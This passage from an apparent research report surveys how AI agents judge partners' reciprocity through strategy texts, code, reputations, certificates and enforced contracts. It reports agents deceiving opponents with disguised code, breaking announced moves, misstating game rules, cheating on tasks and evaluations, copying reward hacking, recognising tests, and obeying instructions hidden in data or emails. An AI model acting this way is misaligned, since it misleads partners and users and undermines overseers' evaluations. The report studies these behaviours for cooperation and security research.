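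In one round, Mirror was the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. To apply Mirror's rule, the model had to work out what Universalizability would do as dictator. That depended on whether a population of Mirrors would share with one another, so the reasoning was circular again. The model reasoned that tit-for-tat players cooperate when they meet, and it chose to share. Glass accepts that logic alone doesn't require this answer, but defends it as what whoever wrote such a strategy probably meant.

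All three models resolved Mirror's cases the same way, but the cooperation comes partly from how they tend to read the strategy. If two agents used different readers and only one reader picked the cooperative answer, that reader's agent would share while the other took. An author could reduce this risk by adding an instruction to share whenever both answers are consistent. Chivalry avoids the problem because it depends on how the recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator, whose own behaviour is fixed.

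### Cooperators who punish each other

Once defectors have disappeared, a strategy that shares with everyone does as well as one that shares only with reciprocators, so sharing conditionally no longer has an advantage. But each unconditional cooperator gives any later defector another 3.43. Two of the nine strategies address this by judging how a recipient treats third parties, a type of rule called a second-order norm.

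Cooperation coalition punishes selfish strategies, and strategies that are generous to them, by taking from both. It is close to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator and has the same harsh consequence for Generous.

Chivalry protects unconditional cooperators by taking from any strategy that would take from them. A strategy gains 0.68 by exploiting Generous, an unconditional cooperator, but each protector then withholds a share worth 3.43. The exploiter therefore gains overall only if there are more than five unconditional cooperators to exploit for each protector.

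The two norms conflict over how to treat Generous. Chivalry would share with Generous, so the coalition counts Chivalry as a subsidiser and takes from it. The coalition would take from Generous, so Chivalry takes from the coalition. Both share with reciprocators and refuse defectors, yet each gets 4.11 from their encounter instead of 6.87.

This conflict also decided first place. The coalition gained about 3.38 by taking from five strategies with which Mirror shared, but it lost Chivalry's share, worth 3.43, so Mirror won by 0.05. The coalition would have come first without Chivalry in the tournament, or with one more strategy like Anti-exploiter. The more robust result is that Selfish and Generous both did badly.

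In Glass's population model, with strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended up split equally among Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous nearly died out. In the other 20%, Chivalry and Generous survived and the coalition nearly died out. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes.

### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write code instead of prose. They first gave each model the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked it to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Replacing the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered this only to 84.2%, so the model was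 mostly following the logic. A smaller model, Mistral Small, improved from 40.2% to 79.7% when it reasoned step by step before answering. The models had more trouble predicting programs that made random choices.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the test covers only how a program plays against an unconditional cooperator. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates both pass, so a good score doesn't show that a model can recognise reciprocity.

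In the main experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. At each of a match's ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program, described a new strategy in words and turned it into code. The two programs then played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code as it played. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told each agent either to maximise its score, to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or to maximise it using deception where that helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten times in the Coin Game, in which a player who takes a coin of the opponent's colour gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2.

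All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the others. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to feint often, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards, when they had a history of play and mostly responded to past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also got simpler, as the agents replaced their code-reading routines with variants of tit for tat. The agents still adapted between stages, and only 9.9% of their later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

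In a side experiment, two agents built on DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, and the programs then played each other for 20 rounds. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's program would have defected throughout because the programs' texts did not match. But the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which could produce similar numbers even if reading the code made no difference.

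Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then modelled a population that began with equal numbers of the three kinds of agent and let the higher-scoring kinds spread. Being able to read code did not guarantee that cooperation would win. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

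### A disguised program

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also instructed the programmer, which was the same model in a second step, to hide this strategy by including a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and never mentioning simulation in the code.

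The finished program had no decoy. It used bland names such as "score_after", but anyone could read the loop that predicted the opponent's move. The loop had to be in the code because the program needed it to play. Code can be confusing, but unlike a written description of an agent, it cannot omit something the agent does.

### When the description is wrong

In Glass's tournament, the model carried out the same text that the others read, so a strategy could not be misrepresented. But the owner of a deployed agent can publish one policy and run another, or the agent may not follow the policy it was given.

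If an agent published Mirror's text but always took, the seven strategies that shared with Mirror would still share with it, and it would score 61.036, more than Mirror scores by following its text. Every other author would have the same incentive to deviate. If they all did, everyone would get 4.11 from each encounter instead of 6.87. Duclaux and colleagues call these undetectable deviations.

A strategy's author could also try to manipulate the model that reads it. A commenter on Glass's original announcement, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, predicted that the most successful entries would be texts that cause a language model to favour them regardless of the other strategy. The reply was that someone reviews the entries by hand and rejects clear attempts, a safeguard that agents meeting outside the game don't have.

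Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured how often agents break their announcements. They put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six games. In each round, the agents made a private plan, announced a move publicly and then chose their actual move. When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game, to 98.6%, for Llama 4 Maverick in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the deviations were already in the private plan.

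In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one, while Llama agents nearly always did the reverse. A counterpart who believed the announcements would have wrongly accepted the GPT-5.2 agents as cooperators and wrongly rejected the Llama agents. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others didn't. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

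*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke their promises in 56.6% of one-shot scenarios. The experimenters assigned those promises, though, so the models may have had little reason to regard them as their own.

Most agents deviate less when they are following a policy rather than trying to win a game. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), all three models declared a strong commitment to their policy in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because every agent gave the same assurance, it could not be used to predict which ones would fail.

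*Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things their deployment does not let them do, for instance because they will no longer be running when the time comes. Such an agent could sincerely promise to reciprocate but be unable to, in which case its statement would be false without being a lie.

There is some contrary evidence from the poker games in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), where agents almost always carried out the decision they stated. Their errors lay in how they got from their reasoning to that decision. But these agents were stating a move they were about to make, whereas a reciprocity condition depends on predicting what the counterpart will do later, when it may have a reason to do something else.

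## Language models that judge partners by past conduct

Agents can break their promises, but their past conduct is harder to fake. A reciprocity condition can therefore rely on past conduct when a counterpart keeps its code secret or its announcements mean little. But a record only covers how the counterpart treated particular partners in particular situations, so anyone relying on it has to infer how the counterpart will treat the next partner.

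### Direct and indirect reciprocity

In direct reciprocity, an agent responds to how its partner has treated it, as tit for tat does. In indirect reciprocity, partners change, and an agent responds to how its new partner has treated others. Online marketplaces depend on indirect reciprocity. A buyer who will never return can still hurt a dishonest seller by leaving a bad review.

Under indirect reciprocity, an agent that punishes a defector can be mistaken for a defector itself. Suppose agent A defects against an honest partner, and agent B sees this and defects when it meets A. If the record shows only that B defected, agent C will refuse to cooperate with B, the next agent will refuse C, and one defection can spread through a population of otherwise willing reciprocators. B could keep a clean record by never punishing anyone, but then A's defection would go unpunished. A reputation system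 therefore has to account for whom a defector was facing. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) call a reputation first-order if it depends only on what an agent did, and second-order if it also depends on the standing of the agent it acted toward.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a rule called Standing, under which agents cooperate with partners labelled good and defect against those labelled bad. Every agent starts out good and becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner, so an agent can punish a bad partner and stay good. Applying the rule takes a lot of information, because an agent's label depends on its partner's, which depends on the labels of that partner's earlier partners, and so on back to the first round.

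Language models don't seem to follow such a rule unprompted. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge moves in a three-player game. Both approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection almost regardless of the other players' reputations. They approved of punishment more readily when the prompt explained that defection is sometimes acceptable.

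### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models cooperate when they can see past conduct, and compared this with two other arrangements. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

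- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs used so far.
- **Public goods.** Three players each keep a point or put it in a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributed point returns only half a point to its owner.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player wants to undercut the other by one, which drives both down to 2.
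- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money while a trustee decides whether to share the returns.

With repetition, a model kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. With simple reputation, it met a new partner each round and saw that partner's last three rounds. With fuller reputation, it also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done, and what their partners had done. In all three conditions, the models knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

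The other two arrangements, mediation and contracts, did not depend on records. With mediation, players could let a mediator move for them, and the mediator followed a published plan that depended on how many players delegated. With contracts, players paid one another according to their moves. The models proposed and voted on the terms, and the experiment applied the payments automatically. Real agents would need some technical or legal means to ensure payment.

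In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator immediately gains 1 point. The defection stays on the record for three rounds, and if later partners respond by defecting, the defector loses 1 point in each of those rounds that takes place. With a 0.8 chance that each round is followed by another, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 1.95 points, which is more than the gain.

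The table puts average payoffs on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after better-scoring models had spread.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
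| **Simple reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Fuller reputation** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Repetition greatly increased cooperation, but much of the gain disappeared when partners changed, even though the models could still see a record of past conduct.

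People also cooperate less when partners change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the language models tested showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, so it was not reciprocating.

### Why more history did not help

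The fuller record is closer to what the Standing rule needs, but the average fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra history became clutter and that the models had no shared norm for interpreting it. Under the reputation mechanisms, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations, and reciprocity did not appear as a reason.

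Learning an established norm may be much easier than creating one from raw histories. In an experiment consistent with this, Lin and colleagues trained a small purpose-built agent, not a language model, in a population that already followed a fixed rule for judging reputations. The agent reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark.

It is safer to conclude that fuller records didn't help than that they did harm. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the averages comes from the Trust game. When Tewolde and colleagues reran the Prisoner's Dilemma with different history lengths and continuation probabilities, the fuller record did better in two of the five combinations.

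Longer records can also reduce cooperation between partners who stay together. *The Memory Curse* (2026) named this effect. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of small open models play each other for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. Seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, which have only learned to predict text. After training on example answers, the drop was 8 points, and after further training on preferences or rewards, it was 11. One possible reason is that a longer record is more likely to contain a defection. Tewolde and colleagues found no such effect when the same partners played repeatedly, but they only varied the history between two and four rounds.

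They also found that under simple reputation, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average Prisoner's Dilemma payoff from 1.54 to 1.32. This is odd because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that agents that passed on written praise and criticism generally cooperated more when the future mattered more, as expected. Written judgments may help because the next agent doesn't have to interpret the history itself.

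The models in the reputation games also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which is the opposite of what a reciprocity condition should produce. Timing probably explains this, because partners without records appeared in the first round, before anyone had lost anything. In later rounds each model also saw its own history, including any losses to defectors, and may have become less cooperative with all partners as a result. It may also have predicted that partners would punish its own defections. Records of defection still counted against partners, and models defected 80% to 100% of the time against those that had just defected.

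### When better-scoring models spread

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared, and the average fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to almost 1. In the public goods game with repetition, it rose from 0.33 to 0.99.

A model's early success in a mixed population did not reliably predict its later success. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B scored second best at the start and second worst at the end, because the models it did well against had become rarer.

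The simulation needs a score for each combination of models. The reputation games don't provide these scores because partners change, so nobody knows whether selection would lead to cooperation in those games too. The simulation also included only six general-purpose models, none trained to exploit the others.

### Paying to check a partner

An agent that doubts its partner can sometimes check instead of refusing to cooperate. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by charging agents to check. In Chen's game, four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows the answer to only one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. An agent can pay one of its four coins to check a part, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers,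 the game eliminates an agent at random.

Three of the agents ran the same model, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games, and counted a drop in checks as trust. Trusting a partner's reliability differs from being willing to return a favour, but in both cases the agent has to use the partner's record to predict its behaviour.

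The table gives the average number of checks the whole team made per game. In the last column, the scripted partner was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten, and the averages cover only those ten.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong once, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
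| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini already made few checks and cut them by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

The models responded very differently to one early failure by a teammate. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did with no history, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner. Opus and GPT-5.1 fell in between. GPT-5.1 also directed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7% without memory. For Opus and Sonnet, that share stayed at about a quarter, so most of their checks went to teammates that had done nothing wrong.

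The models checked the partner less often over the ten correct games, but most still checked it more often than a partner that had never failed. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 24% when the two failures came four games apart. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story from game to game, and that this story is more likely to become "this partner is unreliable" when two failures come together.

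Constant suspicion lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest in every scenario, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1, which checked least when partners sometimes failed, scored highest in every scenario. These rankings depend on the game's harsh penalty for delay. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

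### Newcomers without a record

Any system that relies on records needs a default for agents that have none. The standing rule treats newcomers as good, which amounts to presumed reciprocity. But if new names are free, a defector can change its name after every defection and collect 3 points each time. Starting everyone as bad would prevent this, but nobody would ever cooperate, because a bad agent cannot become good under the rule. Precedent-based reciprocity, where courts require an actual past case, can prevent cooperation in the same way.

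Paid checking avoids both extremes. Opus made 4.86 checks per game with no history and 1.33 with a reliable partner, so a newcomer would cost its team a few coins per game until it built a record.

A defector gains from taking a new name only if models check a partner with no record less than one with a damaged record. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 checked less after one failure and a run of correct games than they did with no history, so a defector with that record would do better to keep its name. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would lose nothing by changing it. The comparison is rough because the models without memory also had no history with the rest of the team.

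The models in the reputation games seem to create a worse incentive. If partners without a record get more cooperation than partners that have just cooperated, even an honest agent might benefit from discarding its record. But every agent was new in the first round, so the experiment doesn't show how an established population would treat a newcomer.

### Does a record survive a model update?

An agent can keep its name while its owner replaces the model behind it. Liu and colleagues show how much training can change a model's behaviour. They used a game where players give up some of their own payoff to benefit others. With the most favourable payoffs and forty visible rounds, base models cooperated 54% of the time. The rate fell to 16% after training on example answers and to 12% after further training. Companies seldom deploy base models as agents, so the drop from 16% to 12% is closer to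 the effect of an ordinary update.

Behavior can change more between model generations. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used, while GPT-5.2 nearly always defected. Anyone who judged GPT-5.2 by GPT-4o's record would have falsely accepted it as a cooperative partner.

Chen limits the trust findings to the six dated releases tested. A reputation system could similarly attach each record to one version of a model, but an established agent would then be treated as a newcomer after every update. As a compromise, the system could carry the old record over and check the agent more often for a while after each update.

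### Training models to reciprocate

Developers could also train reciprocity into a model. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) report the most informative experiment on language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model more points. Models from several families all became greedy when trained against themselves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items.

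Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a move turns out than the player could have expected. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses this sum instead:

own advantage now + c × (own recent advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

Here c is a positive constant. If the game has been going well for the model, its recent advantages are positive, so training also strengthens moves that help the partner. If the partner has been exploiting the model, its recent advantages are negative, so training strengthens moves that hurt the partner. The model therefore learns something like tit for tat, though no one programmed that rule.

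They trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game. In the simpler division game, two trained agents each earned about 110 points per round, while two greedy agents each earned 82.5. Against a greedy agent, a trained agent earned 82 points and its opponent 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator earned 68 and the greedy agent 142. Trained agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 points to the cooperators' 103. Exploiting unconditional cooperators makes them more like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator than Gauthier's constrained maximizer.

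In a harder test, a new agent was trained specifically to beat a fixed opponent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules of the game. But it learned to cooperate with an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, because no other strategy scored higher.

The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires access to both players' rewards, which competing companies might not share, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

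In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without that access, using small models trained only on sequences of play. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The models learned to cooperate when they had to infer from the moves what kind of partner they faced, but they ended up defecting against each other when the researchers identified the partner at the start. Weis and colleagues explain that a model that adapts to its partner during a game is open to pressure from that partner. When two such models pressure each other, both move towards cooperation, but a model that already knows its partner has no reason to learn to adapt.

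## Certificates of identity and contracts that bind

An agent with secret code and no track record can still offer a certificate that proves, for example, who operates it or what software it runs. But a partner that cooperates only on condition of reciprocity wants to know what the agent will do, which is much harder to certify.

### What a certificate can prove

Knowing who operates an agent gives its partner someone to complain to or sue. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a Google protocol in which each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities and how to authenticate with it. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that agents rarely use cryptography to verify the agents they delegate work to. But an agent can still defect even if its operator is verified. A respectable company may tell its purchasing agent to take whatever rivals offer and give nothing back.

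Attestation is signed technical evidence of which software, model or hardware is running. For a short program, it comes close to proving what the program will do. For example, if a partner can read DupocBot's code and attestation shows that this code is running, the partner can work out how DupocBot will act.

A language model's behaviour also depends on what it has just read. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capabilities, the actions its tools make possible, from its context, which determines which of those actions it chooses. Many certificates don't reflect changes to an agent's tools, let alone its context. Under the existing systems that Zhou reviewed, an agent certified to write and test code could add a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials would remain valid.

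### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, designed a system of checks for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and swaps public keys with its partners, so they need no common authority. A request passes through four stages:

1. The calling agent signs the request, and the receiver checks the signature against the agent's identifier.
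2. The receiver checks that a partner organisation issued the certificate to one of its own agents, and that the certificate is still valid.
3. The system compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt (its operator's standing instructions) with approved versions. For the prompt it compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the text changes.
4. As the agent works, the system checks each database read and write against fixed rules. One rule stops an organisation from changing another's records.

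If anything in the third stage doesn't match, the system refuses the request before the model runs. Nguyen and Husain tested this stage only on agents inside the organisation that receives the request. The software they released also lets the receiver check the caller. The caller's host signs a report of what the agent is running, and the receiver compares it with the approved configuration recorded in the agent's identity token.

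They simulated a federation of universities and tried 14 kinds of attack on agents built on five language models. The checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% and took about 174 microseconds per request. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before. The results for five of the attacks show what attestation can and cannot do:

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with checks |
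|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| The agent reads data containing hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The substitute model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did its job, so only attestation could reveal the swap. In the last two rows, every agent is genuine and runs approved software. In one, an agent reads a student's advising notes and may follow an instruction hidden in them. In the other, the request looks exactly like a legitimate task involving two offices. Knowing who operates these agents and what software they run doesn't establish what they will do.

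The simulation ran all eight organisations in a single process on one computer, and Nguyen and Husain did not measure program binaries, host machines or performance under heavy load. The system checked an agent only when a request first arrived, and did not check other agents that the request reached later. Even in the released software, the caller's own host reports which model is running, so it could name the approved model while running another. Security hardware could make false reports harder, but the prototype doesn't use it. Relying on the host's report is a serious weakness for a reciprocity condition, because the operator controls the host and gains most from a false report.

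A more basic problem is that "approved" means approved by the agent's own organisation, so a defector passes every check if its owner approved a prompt that tells it to defect. The hash shows that the prompt hasn't changed, but not what it tells the agent to do. An owner could fix this by publishing the prompt. If an agent claimed to use Mirror's text from Glass's tournament, the hash would show whether that text was its prompt, though not whether the model would follow it.

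A verifier that doesn't trust the host could also rerun some of the agent's recorded requests on the declared model and compare the outputs. Zhou shows that this gives only probabilistic assurance. If a substitute model would be detectable on a share ε of requests, it passes n randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A verifier can be 95% confident only that ε is below 26% after 10 passes, or below 3% after 100. Language models also don't always give the same output for the same request, and the nine that Zhou tested differed 5.8-fold in how consistently they repeated their outputs. A strict comparison would therefore reject some agents that do run the declared model.

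### What the model's name reveals

A verified model name is still useful as statistical evidence. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end of the range, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Gray Swan's figure as cited in the French article *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*.

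A partner who knows only that an agent runs one of these two models, with equal odds, should expect cheating in about 32% of runs. Learning which model it is changes that estimate to 0.8% or 62.8%. Learning only the developer is much less informative, since two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

These rates measure cheating on tasks, not reciprocity. An agent that cheats on a task takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the work as intended, which usually lets down its own user, whereas one that fails to reciprocate lets down a partner, perhaps because its user told it to. A scrupulously obedient agent told to maximise its owner's profit may even defect more often than a careless one. Using Gray Swan's rates as probabilities of defection in Gauthier's formula would therefore be a mistake.

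How often a model cheats can depend heavily on its prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports how 22 models behaved on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. A certificate that covers the prompt therefore adds information, provided that the partner can read the prompt and knows how that model responds to it.

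Certificates of this kind attest to an agent's model and prompt, but not to what the agent has seen other agents do. They would not distinguish an agent that has seen cheating from one that has not. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and found that agents copy cheating they have seen. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

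An operator could instead ask an independent tester to certify that its agent reciprocates. Duclaux and colleagues' point about undetectable deviations applies here, because some models can recognise a test, which makes good results weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Models can also cheat on the test. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task.

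### Making the agent prove each action

If certificates can't establish how an agent will behave, the parties can restrict its actions instead. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to enforce an agreement without trusting the agent. The parties write their terms in a formal language, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the terms. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

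In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. Both sides choose an AI model in advance to rate the hotels, and its ratings count as true. The agency's fee is a separate €300.

1. Both sides use attestation to check that the Airlock is running the agreed software. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and holds the €300 in escrow, which means that neither side can take it before the contract ends.
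2. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking meets the terms, and the Airlock blocks it.
3. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same number.
4. The agent tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and proves that a €900 booking stays within the budget. The Airlock makes the booking.
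5. An email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address. The agent obeys, and the Airlock blocks the message.
6. The agent claims its fee while the visa is still pending. It cannot prove that the job is complete, so the escrow stays where it is.
7. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove completion. The Airlock then pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

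The Airlock uses a model of what each tool can do to work out what the agent must prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement. The agent must prove that, in every situation that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see, the tool has at least one possible outcome and every possible outcome, including any intermediate state, satisfies the contract. Without the first requirement, the second would be trivially true of any action for which the model listed no outcomes.

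After the Aurora booking, for example, the agent can prove that another €1,100 of commitments would stay within the budget, but not €1,101. It can divide the remaining money among hotels in any way. Proofs about single actions also have much less to show than DupocBot's, which have to predict another program's decision. The agent may need a long search to find a proof, but checking it is easy. The agent must supply a proof for any action it wants to take, and without one the action is refused.

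The family never has to judge the agent's disposition. The Airlock stops the commission-seeking booking without detecting the conflict of interest, and stops the passport from leaking without recognising the fraudulent email. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even for a malicious agent, as long as the Airlock works and its models of the tools are accurate. Attestation is more useful for the Airlock than it was for the agent, because the Airlock is an open program with fixed rules, so someone who knows what it runs can largely predict what it will do.

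Real agents could also use this kind of enforcement to guarantee payments like those in CoopEval's contracts.

### Acts that a contract cannot describe

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms. Under the travel contract, the agency's agent could fill all three nights with hotels that pay it commission, as long as each is rated 7 and the total stays under €2,000, even if better and cheaper hotels are available next door. The family could add a clause requiring value for money, but somebody would have to define value or choose an expert to judge it. If flattering photographs mislead the expert, the Airlock will enforce the mistaken rating.

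The two purchasing agents from the start of the report would run into the same limit. A contract could hold each company's data on failing parts until both files had arrived, then release them together, so that neither company could take the other's file and send nothing. A formal clause could check that a file has the right format and covers the right parts, but not whether the company left out its most valuable results. For that, each side would again have to judge the other's honesty or find an expert that both trust.

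A contract can only cover actions that its drafters anticipated, but reciprocity often concerns favours that nobody has yet thought of. Ciliberto and colleagues also develop their framework for one agent under one contract, whereas a mutual exchange would need terms that bind both sides.

### Revealing information only to those who reciprocate

Sometimes the favour to reciprocate is sharing information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, but doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong Country 2 fights. Both suffer a war that they could have avoided if Country 1 had known how strong Country 2's army was.

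Country 2 could invite inspectors to verify its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 could then attack safely. Without that knowledge, Country 1 won't risk a sneak attack, because it would have an even chance of choosing the wrong place and losing more than it could have gained. Country 2 may therefore keep its strength secret and go to war, even though game theorists often expect the option of honest disclosure to solve the problem by making silence look like an admission of weakness.

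Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device, such as a program, that controls what the player reveals and how the player acts. If the other player has submitted the matching device, the first device reveals its owner's information and carries out the agreed plan. Otherwise it reveals nothing to the other player and punishes them. Country 2 would admit the inspectors only if Country 1 had already bound itself to a fair division and not to exploit the weak point. Neither side has to reveal its secrets first, because each device responds to the other's commitments.

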